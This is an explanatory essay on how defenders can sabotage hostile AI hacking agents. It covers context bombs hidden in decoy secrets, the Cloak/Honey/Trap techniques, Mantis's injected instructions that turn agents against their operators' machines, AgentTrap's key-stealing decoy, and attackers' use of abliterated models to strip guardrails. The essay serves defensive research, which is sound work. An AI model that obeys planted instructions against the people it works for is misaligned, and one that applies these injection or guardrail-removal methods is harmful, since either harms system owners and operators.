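# When defenders should be allowed to sabotage hostile AI agents

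## What hostile AI agents are and how they can be sabotaged

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal. It may run commands, open files or send requests to websites. A hostile agent is one that acts inside or against a computer system without the owner's permission, whatever its operator (the person or group running it) intended. Criminals and state-backed groups now use such agents to break into banks, government agencies and companies with little human direction.

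Text that a hostile AI agent reads while it works can mislead it, stop it or turn it against its operator, a weakness that human intruders do not share. During a break-in, the defender controls much of what the agent reads. Sabotage here means deliberately making an agent fail, stop or act against its operator's interests. Some kinds of sabotage stay within the defender's own network, while others reach the operator's computers or those of people uninvolved in the attack. Which kinds a defender should be free to use depends on the law, whether milder measures would work, who else might get hurt, how sure anyone can be about the target, and how the other side might respond.

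### How an attacking agent works

Many attacking agents come from penetration testing, in which an organisation hires experts to break into its systems and report the flaws. A test follows the same stages as a criminal attack: reconnaissance (finding which machines and services the target exposes), scanning those for flaws, exploiting a flaw, gaining higher privileges, and moving on to neighbouring machines. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on using language models for this work. An early system, PentestGPT, could reason about what to try next but produced only text, so a person had to run the commands and report the results back to it. Later systems removed the need for that person by connecting the model to tools, feeding the results back to it and giving it a lasting memory.

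The software that makes those connections, called the harness, works in a loop. The operator states a goal, such as getting into a certain company's customer database. The harness sends the goal to the model with a list of available tools. The model writes a command, such as one that lists the services a server offers. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text so far, which the model reads before writing the next command. The loop continues until the agent succeeds, has nothing left to try or reaches a limit the operator set. The model only produces text, so the harness carries out every action, on a machine the operator chose and with whatever access it has there.

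Operators can start an attack with very few instructions. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a case from Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker asked a model to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without saying which services to look at or how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in the way the organisation's software passed requests to its database.

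The model behind the harness can be hosted or downloaded. A hosted model runs on the computers of a provider, the company that supplies the model, cloud computing or network service an agent depends on. The provider can monitor how customers use the model and close their accounts. It usually also adds guardrails, meaning training or filtering that makes the model refuse certain content or actions. A downloaded, or "open-weight", model runs on hardware the operator controls, where no provider monitors its use. Its guardrails are also easier to remove. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can cheaply retrain such a model until it no longer refuses.

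Until recently, downloaded models were too weak for the job. ARTEX, the tool that has attracted the most attention this autumn, shows how that has changed. It is an open-source penetration testing system, released in July 2026, that anyone can use with a model of their choice. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that its recent users paired it with middling downloaded models and ordinary techniques, and concludes that closing accounts no longer works as a control when attackers run the model themselves. Because the harness and model are separate, an operator who loses one model can plug in another.

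Hostile agents are not expert attackers, and He and colleagues still list attacks with many stages among the things agents do poorly. But Zhuo and colleagues argue that this need not matter much to an attacker who wants money, because an agent can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost and a few successes pay for all the failures. Justin Elze makes a similar point in TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* about persistence and the number of attempts, including follow-up requests that change as the framework runs.

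### Why text can steer an agent

A language model takes in a single stream of text that includes the operator's goal, the harness's list of tools, the agent's own earlier commands and the contents of the file it has just opened. Special markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to give the operator's words more weight than a file's. This training has a strong effect, but the software does not enforce the priority, so a carefully written passage can get past it. Prompt injection is text placed where a language model will read it and written so that the model treats it as an instruction.

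The flaw in the Argentine case was an SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a search box and a badly written program passes them to the database as if the programmer had written them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model has no such clean separation, because its instructions and its data are both ordinary language.

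The US Federal Bureau of Investigation warns companies in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers can hide prompts in emails, invoices or customer tickets to trick the AI tools that process them. It says tools that read outside text should not be able to make payments, change records or alter settings without human approval. An autonomous attacking agent breaks this advice by design, because it reads text written by its victims and runs commands without anyone checking them.

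A hostile agent also cannot stop reading, because reconnaissance consists of reading server greetings, error pages, file names, configuration files and database rows. The defender wrote or can rewrite nearly all of this text. An agent might wipe a laptop because a text file contains an order to do so, whereas a human intruder who opens the same files may well fall for a fake password but will not follow such an order.

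Sabotage may not work, because agents are unpredictable and their operators can protect themselves. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, stress that agents' choices vary and are hard to explain both before and after the event, so a planted sentence that works on one run may do nothing on the next. Operators can run the harness on a disposable machine that holds nothing of value, filter what comes back from the target, or approve risky commands by hand. Approving commands by hand gives up much of the speed that made the agent attractive, but a disposable machine costs little.

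### Five responses, in order of reach

Besides shutting out a hostile agent, a defender can sabotage it in five broad ways. These differ mainly in how far from the defender's own systems they take effect.

1. **Mislead the agent inside one's own system.** The usual means is a decoy, a fake password, file or server that no legitimate user should touch, so that touching it reveals an intruder. Decoys are much older than AI agents and work on people too. Against an agent they have an added use, since every wasted step also uses up computing time that the operator pays for.

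2. **Make the agent stop through what it reads there.** The defender plants text that sets off the model's guardrails, or that leads the model to treat the task as finished or forbidden. The effect is to end the intrusion and nothing more. It is also fragile. A downloaded model may have no guardrails left to set off, and Loui's description of how attackers get round refusals, quoted by Johnson, applies here as well: "you can just start a new session and try, try again".

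3. **Make the agent act, through what it reads, against its operator's machine.** Because the harness runs commands on a machine of the operator's choosing, planted text can induce the model to write a command that does harm there, for example by opening that machine to the defender. TrustedSec warns people who use attack frameworks that running one creates an attack surface of its own. The defender sends nothing out. The agent fetches the text and the damage happens at the other end.

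4. **Enter an outside machine to disable it.** Here the defender, or someone acting for the defender, breaks into the server from which the attack comes and shuts the agent down. This needs no weakness in the language model at all, only a weakness in the server. It also needs the server to be the right one.

5. **Attack the operator's model, data or computing facility.** The aim is to take away the capacity to run agents, by corrupting a model or the data that trains it, or by knocking out the computers it needs. Against a gang using a downloaded model this achieves little, since identical copies are available to anyone. It makes sense mainly against an organisation that builds its own models, which in practice means a state or a large company.

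The order is by distance, which corresponds only roughly to severity. For example, a planted command that erases an operator's disk may do far more damage than a covert intrusion that switches off one program.

### Active defence and hack back

Active defence covers all measures beyond blocking and patching, from decoys on one's own network to action against the attacker. Hacking back is a narrower term for entering or damaging a computer outside one's own network in response to an attack. Planting a fake password file on one's own network is active defence but not hacking back, while breaking into the attacker's server is both.

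The boundary of a defender's own network has long separated acceptable from unacceptable defensive action, for two good reasons. Owners may do more or less as they like with their own machines, but not with anyone else's. Defenders also know more about their own machines. A hospital's technicians know which of their servers the intensive care ward relies on, but they know nothing about the server at the far end of a connection, which may belong to another hospital.

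A defender who attacks a suspect machine may hit an innocent third party, because attackers commonly work through other people's computers or accounts. Lists of suspect addresses also go out of date. An FBI notice came with 102 internet addresses tied to recent attacks (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), but the FBI cautioned that cloud companies may since have reassigned an address to a harmless customer. It told organisations to check the addresses before blocking them. An address needs much more checking before a defender attacks it, because a mistaken break-in damages a stranger's property, whereas a mistaken block turns away some legitimate traffic.

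The remaining worry is retaliation. Attribution, establishing who is responsible for an attack, is slow, and the attacker may turn out to be a government. According to Vehent, Microsoft reported in October that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX to get at a software supplier's customers. A company that struck back at what it believed was a criminal's server might be drawn into a dispute between states.

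Prompt injection strains this old line, which made sense when a defender had to access an outside machine in order to affect it. Now a defender can plant a hostile instruction in a file on their own system, and a computer somewhere else may be harmed. The planted text is a harmful decoy if what counts is where the defender acted, but it looks much more like hacking back if what counts is where the harm falls and whether the defender intended it. The hard cases therefore mostly involve responses that turn an agent on its operator's machine, and they cannot be settled just by mapping which machines belong to whom.

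### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

Attacks run largely by AI have been documented for about a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign of this kind in November 2025. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* lists that campaign among several early cases, along with the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer, from the same month, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed from start to finish.

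Between late September and early October, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches. According to Vehent, the attackers looked for connection points that exposed sensitive fields, swapped in other customers' identifiers to see which were valid, and repeated the queries in bulk. A patient person could have done this tedious work. CrowdStrike identified ARTEX as the tool the attackers used after recovering its settings and session records from the operators' infrastructure.

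Officials were slow to see a general rise in attacks. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted one on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase, according to Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency may have found the increase late because victims tend to report late. The attackers were using what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, software written for authorised testing, with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, lists five frameworks besides ARTEX that the agency named.

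American agencies followed with their own warnings. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the agency that protects US civilian networks, reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using "super intelligence", the administration's official term for AI, had been hitting organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the bureau named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. None of the three agencies gave a count in these statements. The case for a sharp rise rests on their agreement with one another and with the security companies, which is decent evidence that the rise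 is real but does little to show its size.

The NCSC and CISA agree that hostile AI agents add speed and scale to attacks but no new techniques, and the FBI describes AI-run attacks as significantly faster than those that people carry out. The FBI lists quickly reworking a failed request and using newly discovered passwords as typical signs of an agent. When a break-in takes 90 minutes, a person may respond to an alarm too late. The FBI therefore wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, to happen automatically, with people reviewing it afterwards. CISA asks organisations to name in advance who may carry out containment steps that they have already approved and tested.

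Defenders cannot simply respond with agents of their own. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A mistake by a defender's agent may shut down the payroll, whereas an attacker whose agent makes a mistake loses only a few minutes. This makes planted text look attractive, since it is in place before the attack begins, needs no one on duty, and takes effect as soon as the agent reads it.

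Defenders have two reasons not to resort to sabotage too quickly. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and that today's frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though Martin reports its warning that stealthier ones may come. An organisation that has patched its systems and limited its passwords has less need of sabotage, and one that has not is unlikely to plant text that sabotages agents, unless a supplier builds it into the products it sells. Responding faster also does not help a defender identify the attacker. An automatic response that reaches outside the network relies on a guess about whose machine is at the other end, and nobody has had time to check that guess.

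## Planted text that makes an attacking agent stop

The mildest way to sabotage a hostile agent is to end its run. In July 2026, Tracebit, a security company that sells decoys, published a method for doing this, which it called the context bomb. The defender writes a short passage on a topic that models refuse to discuss and hides it in a decoy that an intruding agent will probably open. When the passage enters the agent's context, which is all the text the model uses to write its next words, guardrails trigger and the agent stops.

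### What happens when the agent opens the decoy

Suppose an agent has obtained a junior employee's login to a company's cloud account. Early on, it lists the passwords and keys in the account's secret store and reads them. The defender has added a fake secret that contains the bomb. Opening it sends the defender an alert, as with any decoy, and the harness passes the forbidden text to the model with the rest of the output.

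The refusal can come from the model's own training, which stays with it wherever it runs, or from separate filters that a provider applies to all inputs and outputs. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) illustrates an example in which an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek opens the fake secret, DeepSeek's service returns an error about risky content, and the run halts without the bomb having to convince the agent of anything.

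Tracebit wanted topics that models treat as unsafe but that a company could accept having in its own systems. It mostly avoided hacking as a topic, because an agent that has found the decoy has already shown that it will hack. Passages on dangerous biology worked best against the leading Western models. Chinese models on Chinese services stopped most often at Chinese-language passages on subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

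The text also has to fit in a password field or a database column and work in the middle of an attack. By the time an agent reaches the decoy, its context may hold tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier commands and output, and a passage that reliably causes a refusal by itself mostly fails after that much other text. Tracebit therefore built a program that tried many candidates on an agent in a small simulated account, and fully tested only those that worked there. Adding prompt injection, such as urgent notices or punctuation that imitates the end of a file, often made a passage more effective.

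### The July test

The full test used a cloud account with about 300 resources, laid out to look like a real company's. Tracebit had deliberately included errors that opened ten routes of attack, from collecting passwords to granting oneself administrator rights. Each agent started with the keys of a low-privileged user and was told to act as a security tester, explore everything, achieve as much as possible without destroying anything, and stay stealthy where it could. Five models attacked the account, sometimes with no decoys in it and sometimes with one fake secret that held a bomb.

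Tracebit scored 152 runs. Across all five models, the share of runs that gained administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. The share that also planted a lasting foothold fell from 36% to 1%, and the share that completed any attack route at all fell from 91% to 15%. Tracebit highlighted these results for the individual models:

| Model | Measure | No decoy | With context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
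| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Any attack route | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 (Chinese) | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro (Chinese) | Any attack route | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Chinese) | Any attack route | 80% | 22% |

The strongest attackers, Opus and Gemini, stopped most reliably. Runs that achieved anything usually completed only a minor step before they reached the decoy, because serious attacks need more exploration, which makes the agent more likely to open the fake secret. No run completed an attack route without setting off the alert.

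These effects are large, but they come from a company that now offers context bombs as an option in its product, and the design has gaps. The most obvious is that the comparison runs had no plain decoy, so the test cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy around it. The decoy could have had an effect of its own. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, describes an earlier Tracebit experiment in which merely warning agents that they might face deception made them significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. But when Tracebit ran a different set of attacks in October with ordinary decoys in place, 70 of 71 runs still reached at least one objective. A plain decoy therefore seems very unlikely to have taken Opus from 93% to zero.

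Selection is a more serious problem, because Tracebit says it published the passages that still worked in the full test, after discarding most of the candidates. The figures therefore show how tuned text performs against known models, whereas a real defender does not know which model will attack. The samples were also small. If Tracebit spread its runs evenly, each model had about fifteen attempts under each condition, and zero successes in fifteen is compatible with a true success rate of nearly one in five. Scoring may have been imperfect too, since Tracebit acknowledged in November that its scoring software had sometimes failed to recognise attacks that agents completed in its test accounts. That error would probably affect both sides of the comparison, though.

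Finally, each run was a single attempt. A real operator can open a new session, as Loui described, and tell the agent to skip that secret. The test shows that a bomb ends a session, but it provides much less evidence about whether it ends an intrusion. Tracebit itself tells customers to investigate and contain the attacker as usual.

The July work also left out some important models. Tracebit had no working arrangement to test OpenAI's models, and the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable prevented it from attacking the account. Tracebit did not test uncensored models either.

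### Cloak, Honey, Trap

The idea of setting off an intruder's guardrails is older than Tracebit's name for it. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), presented at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, included it among fifteen techniques. "Cloaks" hide or play down what matters, for instance through a false log entry recording that the administrators have fixed all known flaws. "Honey" lures the agent into revealing itself, for instance with a password containing special characters that a person and a language model copy differently, so that defenders can tell from the login attempt which one made it.

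"Traps" slow the agent down or stop it. The simplest is a loop of files that each point to the next for a missing password. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the loop but followed it again to double-check, and after a few rounds it began to hallucinate files. Other traps present the agent with many fake vulnerabilities, and some lead it to run code on its operator's computer, as the Mantis system also does.

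One text designed to set off guardrails bluntly placed a dangerous question in the greeting a server shows at login. A subtler one was a note mentioning that nobody had permission to run security tests on the machine, which led the model to conclude that it lacked authorisation and stop. In tests on GPT-4o, guardrail text worked 33% of the time by itself and 71% of the time when wrapped in prompt injection. Most of the other techniques became less effective with that wrapping because models noticed the manipulation. Eleven of the fifteen techniques rely on false information rather than commands, and the researchers expected these to keep working longer.

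In the first of two stages of testing, they planted 249 texts in 17 kinds of places, such as file names and web pages, and showed them to three attack systems running on four models from 2024. The texts succeeded between 55% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. But a text containing false information only had to get its claim into the agent's notes to count as a success, which is much easier than stopping an attack.

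The second stage used eleven practice machines of varying difficulty. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each one three times as it was and three times with ten planted items. It broke in on 14 of 33 runs without the planted items and on none of 33 with them. The researchers report this as a 100% success rate for the defense, which is a little generous, since the agent never exploited an entry point on four of the eleven machines even when they were undefended.

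A test by another vendor suggests the same of newer models. Horizon3.ai's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) uses a benchmark by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human attackers. It concludes that deception still works on AI, but for entirely different reasons than on people.

### How attackers adapt

The simplest way for an attacker to get round a context bomb is to use a model that does not refuse. In *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier expects more attackers to run such models locally. An operator can retrain a downloaded model or use "abliteration", which edits the model's internal numbers so that it rarely refuses. A pilot benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails left on abliterated models, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point.

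In September, Alessandro Brucato reported in Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* that the July passages failed against both the original and an abliterated version of Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model. Tracebit had designed those passages to trigger providers' filters, which a private copy of a model lacks unless its operator adds them. Attackers who already run downloaded models, like the recent ARTEX users, may therefore not need to remove any guardrails to get past them.

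Brucato then tried prompt injection alone, using a forged instruction that told the agent to halt. It stopped both versions of Qwen in initial tests. Abliterated models were also worse attackers, gaining administrator access in 2.3% of runs, compared with 20.5% for the original. The two setups differed in other ways, so Tracebit does not attribute the gap to abliteration alone. If the gap holds up, an attacker who switches to an uncensored model to avoid context bombs will have a less capable agent.

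By October Tracebit had moved further away from relying on refusals. Its *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested nine other traps on seven models in 773 runs and left refusals out of the count. Some traps waste effort, such as encrypted files that take work to crack. Another is a fake security report that labels genuine targets as decoys. With all nine in place, 13 of 70 runs reached an objective, compared with 70 of 71 when the account held only ordinary decoys. For the six models with complete cost records, the operator's cost per objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10.

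The fake report alone cut successful runs by four of the seven models from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents accepted its warnings as true and left exploitable targets alone. Cox had written that defenders could not use such warnings, because they do not write the attacker's instructions. Defenders can still deliver the warning by planting the report where the agent will find it.

OpenAI's Astra model was much harder to deceive. It still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs against all nine traps, although its runs lasted 81 minutes on average instead of 9. Tracebit also found that Astra reached objectives sooner when the fake report was present, perhaps because a model that does not believe the report can use its list of things to avoid as a guide. Tracebit says that more capable models are generally harder to deceive and expects its research to end up in their training data.

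Operators can also warn their agents about the traps. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested this against their own techniques by describing the traps to PentestGPT and telling it to avoid them. On GPT-4o, the traps' success rate fell from 84% to 1%, but the agent also rejected 94% of harmless data, which left it almost nothing to use in an attack. A vote among several detection methods worked better for the attacker. The traps then succeeded 14% of the time, and the agent discarded 25% of harmless data.

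The researchers argue that even a 14% success rate is enough, because an agent meets many traps. After ten, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − (1 − 0.142)^10, or about 78%. This assumes that the traps work independently, but an agent that recognises one fake memo will probably recognise the next. The warning also made some models discard less harmless data than GPT-4o did. With the same warning, an agent on Llama 3.1 discarded 29% of harmless data, while the traps worked 21% of the time. An operator attacking thousands of organisations can tolerate losing that much data.

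Filtering out the planted text is even easier. Tracebit concedes that an attacker who expects such text can remove it before the model sees it, and the company has published its passages for anyone to use, so a simple filter would catch exact copies. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist prompt injection, and that some attack agents skip machines that look like decoys.

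The operator can also locate the trap from the point where the agent suddenly halts. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) studied a related case, in which an automated attacker tries many prompts to get past a chatbot's guardrails while another model judges which attempts worked. The attacker can check only K of the promising attempts by hand. If a fraction η of the attempts that the judge selects are real successes, the attacker's chance of finding one is at most 1 − (1 − η)^K. The judge can easily discard obvious refusals, so η stays high and success can become nearly certain as attempts accumulate. If the chatbot instead answers blocked prompts with plausible but useless text, the judge selects many failed attempts, which lowers η and limits the attacker's chance however long the search goes on.

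Intrusions differ from chatbot attacks, so the comparison is only an analogy. But a context bomb resembles an obvious refusal by a chatbot, because the operator can see in the log what the agent read just before it halted and can avoid it in the next run. False documents that leave the agent running reveal much less to the operator.

### Why a defender might still use it

Even a defence that attackers will learn to evade may be worth having if it costs little and does little harm. A context bomb changes only the defender's own account. The text acts on whatever agent reads it, so the defender does not need to know who the intruder is or whose machine the harness runs on. If the attack comes through a hijacked hospital computer, the hospital loses nothing when the agent stops. The agent's operator loses a session and some money, which gives them little excuse to retaliate. Whether halting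 someone's agent legally counts as "damage" depends on the computer misuse statutes.

Text planted to stop an attacking agent may add little protection to a system that its owner has already secured. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set small models to attack a mock database with a page that leaked a working key. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions. Removing the leak cut this to zero in 20, and so did replacing the key with a decoy, so the decoy prevented no more thefts than the repair did. The decoy did improve detection, as the system identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In an earlier trial with the leak still open, the agent went straight for the real key and never looked at the decoys beside it. An agent may likewise never read the planted text if the system has an easy way in.

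That study used decoys without planted instructions, models far weaker than the ones Tracebit tested, and a single weakness that Ghifiardi knew how to fix. Real companies have flaws they do not know about, and a bomb might help with those. It suits an organisation that has done the ordinary security work and wants something to catch what it missed.

### When a legitimate agent reads the text

In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a decoy key fooled both the intruder and a legitimate agent. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the decoy anyway, used it, and lost its access. The cut-off applied only to that agent and was due to expire after 15 minutes. Ghifiardi recommends keeping responses that narrow and reversible, because touching a decoy doesn't prove that an agent is an intruder.

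Tracebit gives two answers to this worry. A company can choose passages that stop other models but not the ones it uses. And an intruder tends to read every secret in the store, whereas an agent fixing a fault needs only one. Both answers help, but neither is complete. A contractor's agent may run on a different model, and an agent auditing a company's passwords will read all of them. Tracebit also chose its passages by giving an agent routine maintenance tasks and seeing which passages stopped it, so the passages it chose stop honest agents too.

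After an attack, planted text can also stop the defender's own AI analyst in the middle of the investigation, if the intruder copied the fake secret into a file or log that the analyst reads. Criminals already plant text deliberately to thwart AI analysis. Tracebit notes that Check Point, a security company, found malware in 2025 with text telling AI tools that it was harmless, and that another company, Socket, found malicious software packages with text written to make AI tools refuse to examine them. Criminals could use any passage that Tracebit publishes for defenders in the same way.

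Planted text that relies on the guardrails of the attacker's model also depends on a fault that providers have good reason to fix. A model that abandons its task whenever a document mentions a dangerous pathogen also fails legitimate users such as biologists, journalists and archivists. As providers make their models better at distinguishing a request for forbidden help from a file that merely contains one, the blunt kind of context bomb should become less effective, whatever attackers do. Text that deceives the agent about its target does not depend on that fault.

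### Traps for unwanted crawlers

Website owners use similar traps on AI companies' crawlers, which are much harder to call hostile. These programs collect web pages to train models or answer users' questions. By convention, a site lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. In March 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced AI Labyrinth for crawlers that do. It adds links that human visitors cannot see, which lead crawlers into a maze of AI-written pages unrelated to the site. This wastes the crawler operator's resources and lets Cloudflare identify the visitor as a bot.

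An agent reading a company's stored passwords is plainly there without permission. A crawler that ignores robots.txt disregards the owner's request, but it reads published pages and bypasses no access control. An AI assistant that opens a page for a user, perhaps to read it aloud to someone who is blind, has an even stronger claim to be there. An owner may still turn all of them away, but refusing to serve a page does much less harm than setting a trap that breaks the visitor's software.

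AI Labyrinth handles this fairly well because it acts only on visitors that follow a link no person can see, and it only wastes their time. By contrast, text on an ordinary public page that halts a model affects every AI reader, including those that respected the owner's wishes.

Such text may also have no effect on the crawlers it targets, because a bulk crawler usually stores the page without a model reading it at the time. *How I Rickrolled an AI*, a post on a personal website, describes an informal test in which the writer put about thirty traps on one page and gave it to ChatGPT. The chatbot recognised all of them and analysed them instead of summarising the page, which inconvenienced only the person who had asked for the summary. When the writer moved the traps into parts of the page that readers never see, ChatGPT summarised the article as if they were not there.

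## Mantis: turning an agent against its operator's machine

Mantis, an open-source system from researchers at George Mason University, can give the defender access to the operator's computer, which a context bomb leaves alone. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes software that runs on the defended server, waits for an agent to break into a decoy, and hides instructions in the decoy's reply. The defender chooses in advance whether those instructions should trap the agent in useless work (the passive mode) or lead it to compromise the machine it runs on (the active mode).

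### How Mantis works

Mantis places deliberately weak decoy services next to the server's real ones. The researchers tested a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a web login page open to a simple SQL injection as decoys. Both weaknesses are common in the hacking exercises that models learn from, so agents tend to try them early. Mantis can also hint that a decoy is vulnerable, using text in its greeting that people can't see.

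Mantis sends its planted instructions only after the agent has broken into the decoy. The researchers say they wait because breaking in is evidence of bad intent and because an agent that has just made progress is easier to steer. They also found that instructions work better when they look like the next step of the agent's own attack than when they tell the model to ignore its orders. Mantis formats the text so that it is hidden from anyone viewing the reply in a terminal or browser, partly to avoid disturbing honest visitors and partly to keep a human attacker from spotting the decoy.

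In the passive mode, which the researchers call a tarpit, the text sends the agent to search a fake file system for data that will supposedly complete the break-in. Every folder contains more folders, which Mantis creates as the agent goes deeper, with names that suggest backups or keys. None of the agents in the tests turned back. Mantis can also return thousands of folder names at a time. This would make a person suspicious at once, but it only makes the agent's next step more expensive, because the model has to read them all. The extra cost was highest for a harness that fed recent output back to the model in full, and low for one that cut long text short.

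The operator does not always pay that bill. Some attackers use illegally resold access to hosted models, and if that access comes from a stolen account, a tarpit may run up charges for the account's owner. This is still much less harm than the active mode can do.

In the active mode, the agent runs a command that connects its machine to the defender's server, which lets the defender run commands on that machine. Models often refused to run an obviously malicious command, so Mantis indirectly gets the agent to run a program without inspecting it first. Once the connection opens, Mantis runs a test command on the agent's machine to confirm that it has control. A person or an automated system can then take over to gather intelligence, seize the machine or enter the attacker's network. The researchers note that the agent would run any other program without inspecting it too, so the same method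 could deliver one that destroys data.

### The 2024 experiments

Pasquini and colleagues tested the only three attack agents whose code they could find publicly: AutoPenAgent, HackingBuddyGPT and PentestGPT, to which they added a module that carried out its suggestions. The agents ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though HackingBuddyGPT supported only OpenAI's models. The targets were three practice machines rated "very easy" on HackTheBox, a training site for penetration testers. Each agent received only the target's address and had at most 30 rounds to find a secret string, called the flag, on the machine. The researchers repeated each set-up ten times.

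The attacker won by retrieving the flag. The defender won if the flag stayed safe and the sabotage succeeded, either by opening a working connection to the agent's machine in the active mode or by keeping the agent in the tarpit until its rounds ran out. Some runs had no winner because the flag stayed safe but the sabotage failed.

The agents captured the flag in 60% to 100% of runs without Mantis and in less than 3% with it. The defender won about 95% of the runs with Mantis. The active mode with the file server as decoy did best, succeeding in 148 of 150 runs. The login page decoy was less reliable because agents sometimes got the SQL injection wrong and moved on to the real service without receiving the planted text.

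The researchers had good reason to use very easy targets. If an agent would have failed anyway, its failure isn't evidence that Mantis stopped it. On two harder machines with no defence in place, PentestGPT failed all five attempts at each.

There are other reasons to be careful with the 95% figure. The agents could run any command, had no warning about planted text, and had nobody watching them. Mantis took over a virtual machine that the researchers had set up for the agent. The result shows that these agents almost always ran the planted command, not that a defender would usually reach a criminal's own computer. Pasquini and colleagues say that a well-isolated machine would limit the active mode. Operators can also warn their agents or filter out known wording, as with context bombs. The researchers argue that Mantis would still force attackers to put people back in charge, which would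 make attacks slower and limit their scale. Schneier wrote in *Prompt Injection Defenses Against LLM Cyberattacks* (2024) that the approach "isn't the solution" but could be part of one.

### How well newer agents resist

The models in that study are now two years old, and developers have since trained models specifically to resist injected instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public contest in which several of the most common tactics, such as impersonating someone in authority, each succeeded in only about 3.4% of attempts. The contest targeted AI agents in general, so its results give only a rough idea of how an attack agent would respond.

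*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) is a closer comparison. It tests a decoy built for the current generation of attack agents. A language model runs the decoy and adapts its replies to what the intruder does. If the agent keeps probing, the decoy eventually claims that it needs an API key, the secret code a program uses to identify itself to a service such as a model provider. The defender wins if the agent finds its own key on its operator's machine and hands it over. The researchers tried this on eight publicly available agents, each with two models and three runs per model.

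The agents gave up a key in 9 of 48 runs (18.8%). All nine cases came from two agents, CAI and pentestagent, running on the Chinese DeepSeek V4 models. CAI gave up its key in five of six runs, even though its instructions tell the model to check replies from the target for malicious content. The smaller, cheaper DeepSeek model complied twice as often as the larger one.

Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 never gave up a key in 18 runs, because the models recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials. They also broke into the real application beside the decoy in 16 of those runs. Another agent, Strix, resisted because it runs its tools in an isolated environment that cannot reach the key, so even a fully deceived model could not have handed it over.

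Wang and colleagues did not test Mantis. Their attack asked agents for a key, whereas Mantis tries to make them run a command that opens the operator's machine. They also ran each combination only three times. Because they tested the Claude models in three agent harnesses and DeepSeek in the other five, the success rates alone cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. The records of individual runs are better evidence that the Claude models spotted the trick.

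A model that resists ordinary planted text may not resist text that someone keeps refining. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its prompts over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret. The only defense that held was ordinary software that checked each answer before it went out, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A defender who plants text has a harder job than that attacker, because an intruding agent may read only a few passages and leave. But the defender can test the text beforehand on the same models, as Tracebit did with its context bombs.

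An operator who switches to an uncensored model to escape context bombs could become more exposed to a defense like Mantis. A reader commenting on Schneier's August post about context bombs suggested that models without guardrails might be easier to trick into giving up their own secrets. This is plausible, since the refusals that Pasquini and colleagues had to work around came from safety training.

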